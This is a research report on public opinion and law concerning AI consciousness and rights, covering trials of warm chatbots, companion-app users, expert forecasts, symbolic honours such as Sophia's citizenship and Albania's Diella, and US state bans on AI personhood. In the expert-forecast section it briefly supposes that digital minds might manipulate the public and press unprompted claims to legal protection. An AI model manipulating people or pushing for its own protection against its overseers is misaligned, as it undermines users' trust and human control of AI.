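At the end of the month, people who had used the warmer versions scored 11 points higher than users of the colder ones on whether AI seems conscious. On a separate measure of whether AI really is conscious, has emotions and feels pleasure or pain, they scored 4.9 points higher. Most participants in the trial still believed AI was not truly conscious. They still thought of their AI as closer to a tool than a friend, although the warmer versions moved them about 14 points towards "friend".

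Repeated use seems to have been necessary for this effect. In a parallel trial, 1,506 people had a single conversation, and the model's warmth had no detectable effect on their belief in real AI consciousness a month later. The researchers did not randomly assign people between the two trials, so the comparison between one conversation and a month of them is less reliable than the comparison between warm and cold models. Still, it suggests that surveys based on a short description or a brief chat may underestimate the influence of AI that people use daily.

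The trial did not ask about rights. It also compared warm versions with deliberately cold ones, so part of the gap may have arisen because the cold versions lowered people's belief that AI is conscious. Most people believed at the end that AI was not conscious, so a five-point rise is unlikely to have made many of them confident enough in AI consciousness to support a law.

A third of the participants had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year, and 4% did so daily. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking behavior, and found that newer models scored higher, by almost one point a year. More people may therefore have the kind of contact that raised belief in the trial. *AI and Consciousness* (2026), a review of the field, reports that a majority of Americans in a 2024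 study by Colombatto and Fleming attributed at least some possibility of consciousness to language models. This is a much lower bar than believing that AI is sentient now, which about a fifth of Americans did in AIMS surveys.

### Users of AI companions

Manoli and colleagues compared 101 heavy users of Replika, a chatbot sold as a companion, with 101 heavy users of ChatGPT. All had used their chatbot for more than three hours a week for at least a month. The survey included statements such as "No one should be able to turn off or kill" the user's own chatbot, and similar statements about AI in general.

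Replika users supported AI rights more strongly than ChatGPT users did, by 0.81 standard deviations for their own chatbot and 0.62 for AI in general. Among Replika users, 28% believed that some AI was already sentient, compared with 9% of ChatGPT users. Within each group, people who wanted rights for their own chatbot usually wanted them for other AI systems too. Affection for one chatbot might spread to others, but the statements about people's own chatbot and about AI in general were also very similar, so a person with firm views would probably answer both the same way.

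These differences do not prove that companionship creates support. Replika users were more inclined to believe that machines have a spirit, and people who believe this may be more likely to choose a companion app. The researchers also recruited some users from Facebook, Reddit and Discord groups, whose members may be especially devoted. Randomly assigning people to a companion or an ordinary assistant, as in the British trial, and then asking them about specific rights would give a much clearer answer.

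Attachment can also exist without any belief in rights. Manoli and colleagues interviewed 30 of the users and found that many struggled to reconcile their deep attachment to their chatbots with their denial that the chatbots had "real" human qualities, such as sentience and rights. When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model in August 2025, users complained so widely that the company temporarily restored it. The episode shows that attached users will act together to keep an AI system available, but customers can demand the return of a favourite product without thinking that it has been wronged.

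So far, AI companions have not raised support in the population as a whole. In the AIMS surveys, agreement with legal rights for AI fell between 2023 and 2026, while chatbots became far more common. If companions do make their users more sympathetic, those users have been too few, or the effect too small, to outweigh whatever is turning other people against the idea. Opinion could also split between a growing minority who regard their AI as a friend and a majority who have come to resent the technology.

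### What experts expect after the first conscious AI

Caviola and Saad collected the experts' forecasts in February and March 2025. They defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and asked only about systems that could benefit or be harmed at least roughly as much as a typical human. For the questions on public opinion, the experts had to assume that the first such system would be a machine-learning model created by 2040, and forecast the situation ten years after its creation. Of the 67 experts, 50 or 51 answered these questions.

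The experts' median forecast was that 60% of citizens would believe digital minds existed. They expected 50% to support basic protection from harm and 30% to support civil rights beyond that, such as self-ownership. Only a tenth of them thought a majority would favour civil rights. They gave a 37.5% chance that digital-mind rights would be among the five most contentious issues in US politics.

The experts disagreed widely about that last figure, and the middle half of their answers spanned almost 59 percentage points. Those who expected a major political fight pointed out that digital minds could argue for themselves in human language, which animals cannot do, and might manipulate the public. Those who thought a fight unlikely expected wars, job losses and the usual political disputes to take up voters' attention. Some thought the political left might eventually adopt the cause but would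 hesitate at first, because many of its supporters distrust the technology industry.

All these forecasts depend on a conscious AI existing. The experts gave a median chance of 40% that one would be created by 2040. Multiplying this by the 37.5% chance of a major political dispute gives:

0.40 × 0.375 = 0.15, or 15%.

This is only a rough guide, because the product of two medians may not match what any expert believes. It also leaves out a dispute over systems that are not conscious but that many people believe are conscious. Convincing behaviour alone could cause such a dispute.

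AI systems may themselves add to the pressure for legal rights. The median expert saw an 80% chance that, a decade after the first digital mind, at least 10,000 digital minds would consistently claim, without prompting, to deserve legal protection from harm, and a 70% chance of similar claims to civil rights. Companies could train their systems not to make such claims, and several experts expected them to do so to avoid controversy or regulation. But they also have a commercial reason to make AI companions warm and expressive. Their choices could therefore push public belief in either direction, whatever the systems actually experience.

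A forecast of 60% belief implies a large change from the present. Caviola and Saad cite a 2025 study by Ladak and Caviola in which about 25% of people thought AI could ever have "real feelings", 44% thought it impossible and 31% were unsure. When participants imagined a future in which all relevant experts were certain that some very human-like AI systems had subjective experience, most still doubted that the systems would have much of it. Expert agreement alone might not persuade the public, and the forecast may depend on people's direct experience of talking to the systems.

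By contrast, the forecast of 30% support for civil rights implies little growth. In 2026, 31% of AIMS respondents already agreed with legal rights for AI, although the two questions used different terms. The experts apparently expected many people to accept that AI is conscious and still withhold rights from it. Their reasons included that people would not want to lose power or the economic benefit of obedient machines.

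Caviola and Saad recruited participants through digital-minds research groups, academic networks and AI safety and policy organisations. Most participants had some connection to AI safety, to the online forum LessWrong or to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. People in these circles tend to take conscious AI seriously, so their answers probably overstate the chance that it will arrive soon.

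The effect on forecasts of public opinion is harder to judge. People who care about an issue may exaggerate how much others will come to care. But these experts were pessimistic about the public in one respect, since most expected citizens to greatly underestimate how much digital minds could benefit or be harmed. The forecasts are best read as the opinions of a small group of people who have thought about the subject more than most and often disagreed with one another.

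### How forecasters misjudged the 2021 survey

Forecasters who tried to predict public opinion on AI rights guessed too low. *Data Publication for the 2021 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, 2022) compared the survey's results with predictions from Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events. The Sentience Institute ran the survey in November and December 2021. For two weeks in March 2022, before the institute published the data, between 30 and 47 forecasters predicted the answer to each of five questions.

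| Position in the survey | Median forecast | Survey result |
|---|---|---|
| Sentient AI should have legal rights | 14.8% | 37.2% |
| The world should ban the development of sentient AI | 24.4% | 57.7% |
| AI welfare is one of the most important social issues today | 3.7% | 30.3% |
| AI may harm future generations | 65.7% | 69.2% |
| AI could ever be sentient | 38.6% | 34.8% |

The forecasters underestimated support for legal rights by more than half. A little of the gap arises because the institute excluded respondents with no opinion, about 14% of the sample. Including them would reduce support from 37% to about 32%, still more than twice the forecast. The institute's own researchers also made predictions, giving ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing each result. Only 69% of the results fell inside those ranges, and most of the ranges that missed were too low.

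The forecasters made their largest proportional error on the statement that AI welfare is among the most important social issues in the world. Almost a third of respondents with an opinion agreed with it, a year before ChatGPT was released. It is hard to believe that so many Americans ranked AI welfare alongside health care or crime. Many probably agreed because the statement sounded kind and agreeing required nothing of them. The forecasters may instead have been roughly right about how much people cared but underestimated how readily people agree with survey statements.

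*AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) similarly questions whether people who support AI welfare in principle would accept real sacrifices for it. It also notes that the results of an earlier Sentience Institute survey on factory farming failed to replicate. The forecasters' error therefore doesn't prove that there is hidden demand for AI rights.

In 2021, the public was more willing than expected both to give sentient AI legal rights and to prevent anyone from building it. These two surprises have different implications for policy, so the forecasting error does not show that forecasts should always be higher.

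## What did Sophia's citizenship and similar gestures achieve?

The best-known official honours for AI systems brought publicity to the people who announced them but gave the machines no enforceable rights. In October 2017 Saudi Arabia declared the robot Sophia a citizen, and the following month a Tokyo ward made a chatbot a resident. In 2025 Albania's prime minister announced an AI minister. The European Parliament's suggestion of "electronic persons" was a more serious attempt to change the law, but Parliament rejected legal personality for AI three years later. There is little evidence on whether these episodes affected the chances of an AI rights law.

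| Case | What officials announced | Effect in law |
|---|---|---|
| "Electronic persons", European Parliament, February 2017 | A request to consider a new legal status for advanced robots | None |
| Sophia, Saudi Arabia, October 2017 | Citizenship | No known decree or enforceable right |
| Shibuya Mirai, Tokyo, November 2017 | Residency in Shibuya ward | An honorary certificate |
| Diella, Albania, September 2025 | A post in the cabinet | The prime minister became responsible for the system |

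### Sophia in Riyadh

Hanson Robotics, a Hong Kong company, first switched on Sophia, a robot with a lifelike human face, in 2016. On 25 October 2017 the company showed it at the Future Investment Initiative, a conference in Riyadh. CGTN's *In a first, Sophia the humanoid robot gets Saudi citizenship* explains that the Saudi state's Public Investment Fund hosted the conference, which promoted the kingdom's economic plan, Vision 2030.

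The moderator, the American business journalist Andrew Ross Sorkin, announced the award on stage. According to *Saudi Arabia grants citizenship to a robot for the first time ever*, he told the robot that it had "been awarded the first Saudi citizenship for a robot", and it thanked the kingdom. When he asked why it looked happy, it said it enjoyed the company of clever people, especially "rich and powerful" ones. The Saudi government's Center for International Communication also announced the award in a press release and on Twitter.

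No decree or change to Saudi nationality law is known to have followed. Dezeen, a design magazine, reported that nobody at the event discussed the details, and that it was unclear whether Sophia would have the same rights as human citizens. The clearest official explanation came from Saud al-Qahtani, a royal court adviser, who Weeportal reported had described the nationality and passport as a symbolic gesture to present Neom, a planned $500 billion city.

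Hanson Robotics continued to own, transport and exhibit Sophia after Saudi Arabia granted the robot citizenship. Some later accounts call Sophia the first robot to become a legal person, because citizenship normally presupposes legal personhood. But if Saudi officials had taken the citizenship literally, they would have had to ask how a company could own a citizen. In 2021 a self-portrait credited to Sophia sold for nearly $700,000, and the robot had no legal capacity to keep any of the money.

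Sophia's abilities were modest. DW's *Saudi Arabia grants robot citizenship* (2017) reported that the robot could recognise faces and imitate 62 human expressions. It answered many questions with lines written in advance, and it had no working legs until about January 2018. Experts who reviewed its partly public code told the news site Quartz that it was best described as a chatbot with a face.

David Hanson, the founder of Hanson Robotics, had called Sophia "basically alive", which James Vincent of The Verge described as "grossly misleading". Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, dismissed the robot in cruder terms and blamed journalists for covering it. Ben Goertzel, then the company's chief scientist, admitted it was "not ideal" that some people thought Sophia had human-level intelligence. He defended the show by arguing that a smiling robot face makes people feel that such intelligence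 may be near.

### Women, migrants and the robot citizen

Much of the criticism concerned Saudi Arabia's treatment of human beings. In October 2017 a Saudi woman needed a male guardian's permission to travel abroad or marry. The government had announced that it would let women drive, but the ban stayed in force until June 2018. Sophia had appeared on stage without a guardian or a headscarf, and Arabic-speaking social media users complained that the robot already had more rights than women.

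Others compared Sophia with the kingdom's migrant workers. Under the kafala sponsorship system, foreign workers generally needed their employer's consent to change jobs or leave the country, and even lifelong residents had little hope of becoming citizens. CGTN observed that the robot had gained citizenship ahead of hundreds of thousands of expatriates. Ali al-Ahmed, a Washington-based Saudi critic of the kingdom's government, asked whether Sophia had converted to Islam, since he understood that the kingdom did not naturalise non-Muslims.

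These critics were mostly using the robot to embarrass the government, and many of them would presumably have been content for Sophia to have no status at all. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson objected to the idea of robot citizenship itself. She asked what it would do to people to think they could buy a citizen, or turn a supposed equal on and off.

Hanson said the award surprised him. In December 2017 he defended it by saying that Sophia would use its citizenship to advocate for women's rights. But his company controlled the robot, so any such campaign would have been the company's own, and Hanson could have advocated for Saudi women without the robot having citizenship. Simon Nease, writing in the *Penn Political Review*, interpreted the award as a bid to attract AI and robotics companies to Saudi Arabia.

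Sophia's citizenship mainly benefited Hanson Robotics and the organisers, who got worldwide coverage for their investment conference. Arab News' *Saudi Arabia becomes first country to grant citizenship to a robot* (2017) described hundreds of delighted delegates holding up their phones. Less than a month later, the United Nations Development Programme named Sophia its first Innovation Champion for Asia and the Pacific.

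### A chatbot resident in Tokyo

In November 2017, the Tokyo ward of Shibuya gave a special residence certificate to Shibuya Mirai, a chatbot on the messaging app LINE. The ward gave it the character of a seven-year-old boy who liked taking photographs and watching people. Officials hoped it would make local government more approachable and help them hear residents' opinions.

A ward cannot confer Japanese nationality, and the certificate did not let the chatbot vote, claim benefits or own anything. The ward gained cheap publicity for a new service. Reporters were mostly amused, probably because the gesture was clearly playful and local officials in Japan had given similar certificates to cartoon characters.

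A ward in Yokohama had caused more trouble in 2003 by issuing a residence certificate to Tama-chan, a wild seal that had turned up in local rivers. The law then kept foreign residents off the resident register, and a group of them painted whiskers on their faces and asked for certificates too. As in Riyadh, excluded people used an honour for a non-human to publicise their own complaint.

### The European Parliament's "electronic persons"

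On 16 February 2017, eight months before Sophia appeared in Riyadh, the European Parliament adopted a resolution on civil law rules for robotics, drafted by the Luxembourg socialist Mady Delvaux. The vote was 396 to 123, with 85 abstentions. In one paragraph, Parliament asked the European Commission to examine several ways of compensating people injured by robots, including compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and, in the long run, electronic personality for the most sophisticated machines.

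The resolution did not create that status, because normally only the Commission can propose EU legislation, and a request from Parliament does not oblige it to. The proposal was mainly about liability, and nobody had suggested letting an electronic person vote or protecting it from being switched off.

In April 2018 more than 150 experts in AI, robotics, law and ethics published an open letter to the Commission opposing the idea. They considered three legal models for an electronic person and rejected each:

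- If a robot's status were modelled on that of a natural person, it would acquire human rights, such as the right to dignity, and these would conflict with the rights of actual humans.
- A status modelled on a company's would not fit, because human beings stand behind a company to represent and direct it.
- The trust, an arrangement in English-speaking legal systems for managing property on someone's behalf, also needs a human to take ultimate responsibility.

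The second objection is weaker than it looks, because a legislature could require a human or a company to represent an electronic person. Supporters of the proposal had compared the new status to that of companies, which cannot marry, and said that robots would not be able to marry either. But if a human has to represent the robot anyway, victims could claim against that human. Nathalie Nevejans, a French law lecturer who helped organise the letter, also suspected manufacturers of wanting the new status to escape responsibility for their products.

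The Commission did not take up the idea. In 2019 an expert group it had appointed to study liability concluded that autonomous systems did not need legal personality, because existing persons could bear responsibility for the harm these systems cause. Parliament then changed its position. In a resolution of 20 October 2020 on liability for AI, it found legal personality unnecessary, reasoning that damage nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with a system. In a resolution on intellectual property adopted the same day, Parliament also opposed legal personality for AI because it might weaken the incentives of human creators.

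No robot gained any legal status from the process. Its main practical result was to shift discussion towards rules for the people who make and operate AI. That made the proposal useful to accident victims, whose need for compensation had prompted it, even though Parliament abandoned its original approach.

### Albania's AI minister

Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's portal for public services. That September, Prime Minister Edi Rama announced that it would become a minister and make public tenders "100% incorruptible". The name means "sun", and the system appears on screen as a woman in traditional dress.

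Holding office is a political right, the kind that Americans in Dreksler and colleagues' survey were least willing to give an AI. Albanian law did not give Diella that right either. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reports that the presidential decree on the 16-member cabinet did not list Diella and instead made Rama responsible for "the establishment and functioning of the virtual minister". Article 100 of the constitution requires every member of the Council of Ministers to be a natural person. When journalists asked President Bajram Begaj whether the appointment was unconstitutional, he avoided calling it a ministerial post, according to CP24 (2025).

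On 18 September Rama used part of his time in parliament to play a video of Diella. "I may not be human, but I am constitutional," the avatar said. Opposition members, who already disputed the May election, banged on their desks and walked out, and the session ended after 25 minutes without the usual debate. Artan Fuga, a professor of communications, told DW that Rama had used AI "to create a second center of attention", so that the opposition argued about an avatar instead of the government's legitimacy. In October Rama told a conference in Berlin that Diella was pregnant with 83 children, meaning one digital assistant for each of his party's members of parliament.

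Anila Bisha, the actor who lent Diella her face and voice, did not know about the speech and had not agreed to the role. She told AFP, in Citizen Digital's *The woman fighting to reclaim her face from Albania's 'AI minister'* (2026), that she had agreed only to appear on the services portal, under a contract that ended in December 2025. On 23 February 2026 an administrative court refused to suspend the use of her image while she pursued her case. Her lawyer planned to claim €1 million, and a government spokeswoman called the suit "nonsense".

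Bisha's choice of defendants shows how little legal standing the virtual minister has. According to DW, she sued Rama, the Council of Ministers, a private company and the agency that built Diella. A human minister accused of misusing someone's image could be sued personally, but Diella has no money to pay damages and cannot answer a claim.

That agency, the National Agency for Information Society, is under investigation. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), drawing on reporting by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, says prosecutors accuse senior officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks. Authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets. The tenders in question did not include Diella's development. As of August 2026, prosecutors had charged the agency's director and deputy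 director but had not indicted them.

Fourteen months after the appointment, the government was only about to start building the procurement system that Diella is meant to oversee. Rama presented the plan on 17 November 2026 in a speech published in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*. Diella is to assemble a digital file on each business from more than 40 public registers, and to supervise the drafting of technical specifications and the evaluation of bids. According to the agency's summary, humans will still make the decisions. Kokonozi (2026) reported for the public broadcaster, in *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*, that a second virtual assistant, Gjoni, will soon join Diella.

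The new system may yet make procurement less corrupt, and businesses would benefit from less paperwork. So far, though, the ministerial title has mainly helped Rama attract attention at home and abroad. The title has not made Diella independent of Rama, since the decree put him in charge of Diella.

### Effects on the prospects for real rights

A symbolic grant could help a later bill by making the idea familiar. In 2017, the magazine Dezeen suggested that Sophia's citizenship might work similarly to the European Parliament's proposed status. Legal scholars have also cited the gestures, though not always as precedents. In a 2020 article on AI and legal personality, Chesterman called Sophia and Shibuya Mirai gimmicks and treated the European Parliament's resolution as the case worth analysing.

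The best evidence that Sophia's citizenship did harm is the 2018 open letter against electronic persons. Its signatories complained that the proposal reflected an exaggerated view of what robots could do, distorted by science fiction and "a few recent sensational press announcements". They did not name Sophia, but the robot's citizenship, announced in Riyadh six months earlier, was the most famous announcement of that kind. Parliament had adopted its resolution before Sophia became a citizen, so the award cannot have inspired the proposal, though it may have made the proposal easier to mock. The signatories had several legal objections, however, and would probably have opposed electronic persons anyway.

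The American participants in Lima and colleagues' 2020 study opposed giving AI a nationality, so the publicity for a robot citizen had evidently not made the idea popular. But nobody had asked the same people, or a similar group, about this before October 2017, and the AIMS surveys began only in 2021, so surveys cannot show whether Sophia raised support, lowered it or had no effect.

The timing of American exclusion laws does not suggest a quick backlash either. Idaho passed the first in 2022, more than four years after the Riyadh announcement and three years before Diella's appointment. Sponsors could have had Sophia in mind, but evidence is lacking that legislators relied on it to argue for or against AI rights.

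Lima and colleagues' experiment gives an indirect reason to doubt that such gestures help. Participants became less opposed to AI rights after reading that companies and a river hold rights. Those examples are persuasive partly because the rights are real, since a company can go to court and win. Sophia, though a citizen, cannot sue anyone and belongs to a company. Researchers could test whether this difference matters by telling some participants about the river and others about Sophia, then asking both groups about the same rights.

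The reaction to Diella suggests that people may also judge the idea by the politician who promotes it. Bisha told AFP that people who dislike the prime minister now hate her, although she had only lent the system her face. A modest bill on AI property or contracts could suffer similarly if voters associated it with a leader's publicity campaign or a corruption case.

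## Why are legislatures banning AI personhood?

Between 2022 and 2026, Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee enacted laws that deny AI systems legal personhood. The sponsors in Idaho and Utah were worried mainly about personhood for rivers and animals, and AI was one item on a longer list. Since 2025, many sponsors have written bills about AI alone, citing their religious view of human beings, a fear that companies will blame software for harm, and the safety of children.

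AI Frontiers counted bills to ban AI personhood in 12 states by 1 September 2026. Two weeks later Adrielle Camuel, a Democrat in the Kentucky House, announced another, which brings the total to 13 states if the earlier count did not already include Kentucky.

| State | Bill | House | Senate | Date | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | HB 720 | 50–17 | 30–5 | Signed 31 March 2022 | Forbids granting AI personhood |
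| North Dakota | HB 1361 | 85–5 | 47–0 | In force 12 April 2023 | Excludes AI from the statutory definition of "person" |
| Utah | HB 249 | 58–11 | 19–6 | Signed 20 March 2024 | Forbids state bodies to grant or recognise AI personhood |
| Tennessee | HB 849 / SB 837 | 93–2 | 26–6 | Public Chapter 781, April 2026 | Excludes AI from the statutory definition of "person" |

### Idaho and the rights of nature

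In 2020, before Idaho passed its law, Florida stopped its local governments from recognising legal rights for plants, animals or bodies of water, after residents of Orange County campaigned for the rights of two rivers. Debele, in *Utah Advances Anti-Rights of Nature Bill with Implications for Artificial Intelligence*, mentions a similar measure in Ohio. Idaho's law was the first of these to include AI.

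In February 2022, nine months before the release of ChatGPT, the Republican representative Tammy Nichols introduced a bill to deny personhood to "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, animals, and inanimate objects". *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman 2026), a law review article that draws on recordings of the hearings, reports that Nichols accused unnamed groups of using personhood to keep people from using natural resources. She later told senators that the agriculture industry had brought the issue to her because it feared personhood for farm animals would damage its business.

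The first draft was so carelessly worded that, read literally, it might have stripped both people and companies of their legal status, since human beings are animals and a company is arguably an inanimate object. Within a week Nichols replaced it with House Bill 720, which limited its ban on animals to "nonhuman" ones and preserved the status of existing companies and municipalities.

Nichols gave only one example about machines, a robot brothel in Texas where she said people were about to give the robots workers' rights. Liebman found no sign that anyone had suggested this. A Canadian company had announced the brothel in 2018, and Houston's city council banned such businesses before it could open. The company had no motive to seek rights for its dolls, since it would have had to pay them. Nichols also described a tree in Georgia that supposedly owns itself and an orangutan that had kept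 its legal personhood when it moved from Argentina to Florida. No court has ruled on whether the tree owns itself, and an Argentine appeal court had already overturned the finding that the orangutan was a person.

When a colleague asked whether anyone in Idaho was seeking personhood for non-humans, Nichols said no and called the bill "proactive". Senator Michelle Stennett pointed out that Idaho already recognised corporations, which are not human either. Senator James Patrick supported the bill, telling the Senate, "I love my tractor, I love my car, but they don't count." The governor signed it on 31 March 2022, according to the official history of the Idaho Legislature's *House Bill 720* (2022), not late in the year as AI Frontiers reports.

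### North Dakota and Utah

AI mattered more in North Dakota. The House Human Services Committee's *2023 House Standing Committee Minutes* (2023) include testimony from the sponsor, Republican Cole Christensen. He had read an article about nature as a legal person and another about whether an AI could be an inventor on a patent. The second suggested that a legislature could make AI a legal person. Christensen wanted lawmakers to rule that out, and objected to putting human rights on the same level as those of "spiders, rocks, or artificial intelligence".

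One resident wrote in to warn that machines that knew they were smarter than people might want human rights, and asked for a law to prevent it. Another, an electrical engineer, argued that people can copy an AI program in seconds, and that its builder would escape the consequences of any harm if victims had no person with a bank account to sue. Bloomberg Law's *Conspiracy Theories Give a Boost to State Efforts to Tackle AI* (2023) attributed the law to fears that digital systems would replace human government. Like Salib and Goldstein, these people were concerned with human safety, but they concluded that it required denying AI rights.

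Christensen's original text would also have denied personhood to corporations, except those that already had it, so a company founded the following year might not have legally existed. The Senate Judiciary Committee replaced the prohibition with a definition. The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361* (2023) defines "person" to include individuals, organisations and government bodies, and to exclude AI, animals, environmental elements and inanimate objects. The law took effect on 12 April 2023, according to the North Dakota Legislative Council's *2023 North Dakota Century Code Title Summaries* (2023). AI Frontiers counts it as a ban on AI personhood. Liebman does not, because the law defines a word in the state's code and does not forbid anyone to grant personhood.

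Walt Brooks, the Republican representative who sponsored Utah's House Bill 249, got the idea from a constituent and at first "just laughed". After searching online, he decided that environmentalists were using personhood as a "weapon", citing a river in Brazil, an elephant at the Bronx Zoo and dairy cows. Several opponents testified on behalf of the Great Salt Lake, and one cited a survey in which 60% of Utahns at least somewhat supported a rights-of-nature approach to protecting it. The Senate still passed the bill without debate. KSL's *Utah passes new bill to define personhood amid environmentalist pushback* reported that the vote followed party lines.

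In committee, Senator Michael Kennedy asked how anyone could give a cow a driver's license. Yet he thought the legislature could give the lake a right to keep functioning, provided nobody called it a person. He objected partly to the word "person", much as some participants in Lima and colleagues' experiment objected to the word "right".

Votes on the bills in Idaho and Utah split clearly along party lines. Liebman counts 34 Democrats against and three in favour, compared with five Republicans against and 162 in favour. The last figure is slightly too high, because the four recorded votes add up to 157 in favour from both parties.

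### Bills about AI itself

Party mattered much less in 2026. FastDemocracy, a website that tracks legislation, records that Tennessee's bill passed the House by 93 to 2 and the Senate by 26 to 6. Republicans held about three-quarters of the House seats, so most House Democrats must have voted yes. Oklahoma's House passed its own bill by 94 to 2 in March 2026, according to *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, an article in The Regulatory Review by Tony Rost, director of an organisation called The Harder Problem. That September, AI Frontiers did not list Oklahoma among the states that had enacted a law.

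Democrats in Idaho and Utah may have been defending rivers and animals more than AI. If so, they would have little reason to object to a bill that mentions only AI. North Dakota's law does not fully fit this explanation, because the Senate passed it unanimously even though it covers nature and animals. By the time of that vote, however, the bill contained only a definition.

Camuel's bill in Kentucky also suggests that banning AI personhood is no longer a Republican cause. According to *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026), the bill would confirm that AI is not a person and that nobody can use it to avoid criminal liability. *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility* (Buczek, 2026) describes the bill as aimed at people who commit crimes with AI and then deny responsibility.

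Legislators have also introduced bills in Ohio, Missouri, Wisconsin, South Carolina and Washington. *Why States Are Right To Reject AI Legal Personhood* (Terjesen and Ryall, 2026), an opinion piece for The Epoch Times, lists Pennsylvania as well.

These near-unanimous votes are much more lopsided than public opinion. In the 2026 AIMS survey, 31% of respondents with an opinion supported legal rights for AI, but only 2% of the votes cast in Tennessee's House were against the exclusion bill. The two figures do not measure quite the same thing, because a legislator can support the definition and still favour some protection for a future sentient machine. Still, the minority who sympathise with AI rights seem to have had little influence on how their representatives voted.

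### Ohio's House Bill 469

Idaho's law is two sentences long, while the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* has twelve sections covering subjects from marriage to accident reports. Its sponsor, the Republican Thaddeus Claggett, chairs the Ohio House Technology and Innovation Committee, according to Pluribus News' *States want to clarify*. The bill became so well known that the comedian Stephen Colbert joked about it in a monologue.

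The bill's definitions are very broad. "AI" includes any software that can simulate a humanlike function such as problem solving, even by following fixed rules, so a chess program would qualify. An "owner" is any person or company that creates, controls, deploys or operates a system. The bill also defines "emergent properties" as behaviour that nobody specifically programmed, but the term appears nowhere else in the text. The drafters may have deleted a provision that used it or taken the definitions from another text.

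**Sentience.** The second section of Ohio's bill declares AI systems nonsentient "for all purposes under the laws of this state", denies them any form of legal personhood, and says the law may not consider them conscious or self-aware. The four enacted laws contain no comparable declaration. Idaho's legislature could prohibit cruelty to AI without contradicting its ban on personhood, but in Ohio such a rule would conflict with the declaration that AI systems are not sentient.

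**Marriage.** No AI system could be the spouse or domestic partner of a human or another AI, and any attempted union would be void. AI Frontiers notes that no jurisdiction currently allows people to marry AI systems.

Ohio's bill would bar AI systems from serving as officers, directors or managers of a company or partnership. This would at least prevent their formal appointment, whereas the enacted laws leave open whether software may run a company.

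An AI system could not own or control land, intellectual property, bank accounts or digital assets. Anything it generated or managed would belong to the person responsible for its "development, deployment, or operation". If a bank used a trading program that one firm had built and another ran, the clause would not settle which of the three owned the profits, though a contract between them probably would.

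The remaining seven sections concern safety and responsibility for harm. The owner or user who directed the AI would be responsible for harm it caused, even if someone had misused it. Developers and manufacturers would be liable if a defect in design, construction or instructions caused the harm. Since the definition of "owner" includes whoever created the system, a developer might also be liable under the first rule, and courts would have to decide how the two rules interact.

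The AI itself could not be liable, and any attempt to hold it liable would be void. Owners would have to supervise systems that could affect people's welfare, property or safety, and calling a system "aligned" or "ethically trained" would not excuse them. They would also have to report incidents that caused death, serious injury or major property damage.

One section of the bill protects parent companies. A victim could not hold an AI company's parent liable without showing, for example, that the parent had deliberately underfunded a subsidiary to avoid paying damages. Corporate law already shields parent companies in most cases, but the section is notable in a bill that aims to stop companies from using their AI systems to avoid liability.

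Missouri's House Bill 1462, the *AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act*, is similar to Ohio's bill. According to the Missouri House's official summary, it would also declare AI non-sentient and ban it from legal personhood and marriage. Wisconsin's Assembly Bill 959, which legislators considered in 2026, would have barred AI from marriage and any other rights or responsibilities, and declared that it is not conscious, sentient or self-aware. According to AI Frontiers, these newer bills commonly address property, corporate office and responsibility for harm.

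Much of Ohio's bill would work without its second section, which declares AI non-sentient and is the only part that takes a position on a scientific question. A legislature can make owners pay for damage, require them to report accidents and forbid software to hold property without deciding whether software has experiences.

### Shared text and scattered opposition

Legislators have copied from one another. Idaho's law preserves the status of any "municipality, organization, corporation, or other legal or business entity" that the state already recognised. The original version of North Dakota's bill, which legislators considered a year later, contained the same wording. According to The Regulatory Review, bills in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri reproduce Utah's list of 11 excluded categories, which includes weather, atmospheric gases and astronomical objects. Ohio's bill and a Missouri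 bill summary share the phrase "consciousness, self-awareness, or similar traits of living beings".

State legislators regularly borrow from other states' public laws or from model bills, so copying does not prove that one group directs the campaign. But it explains why some bills cover both AI and the weather. Washington's bill followed a November 2024 vote in the city of Everett to give the Snohomish River legal rights. The bill's sponsor, Republican Hunter Abell, described it as a response to "a radical, anti-development agenda". A legislator who copied the list for that reason would also have copied its ban on AI personhood.

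Most opponents of these bills campaigned on issues other than AI rights. In Utah, they included Save Our Great Salt Lake and a national environmental group that asked the governor to veto the bill. In North Dakota, the state's Catholic Conference spoke against HB 1361, while the Greater North Dakota Chamber was neutral. Supporters in North Dakota seem to have been better prepared, since three residents submitted the same sentence warning that rights for computers, animals and nature "would degrade human dignity".

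### Religion, liability and child safety

Claggett expects AI systems to "forever and always be non-sentient", and has explained his certainty by citing *imago Dei*, the doctrine that God made humans in God's image. AI Frontiers quotes him as saying that a donkey's ability to speak "does not make the donkey a human", apparently a reference to the talking donkey in the Book of Numbers. Mark Pody, who sponsored the Tennessee bill in the Senate, wanted a line between AI and "God-created life", according to the Tennessee House GOP's *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026).

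Research on consciousness is unlikely to change the minds of people who hold this view. If rights come from being human, a machine would not qualify even if everyone agreed it could suffer. *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, an article in the *California Law Review*, notes that the states with laws against AI personhood, Idaho and Utah, also have laws declaring embryos to be people. This combination makes sense if rights come from being human, even though an embryo and a future AI might both be called potential persons.

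The doctrine that God made humans in his image is harder to reconcile with corporate personhood, which all four states kept. Legislators accept companies as legal persons because it is useful, even though companies are not made in God's image. A religious objection to treating AI as the equal of humans therefore does not by itself rule out letting AI sign contracts where that is useful.

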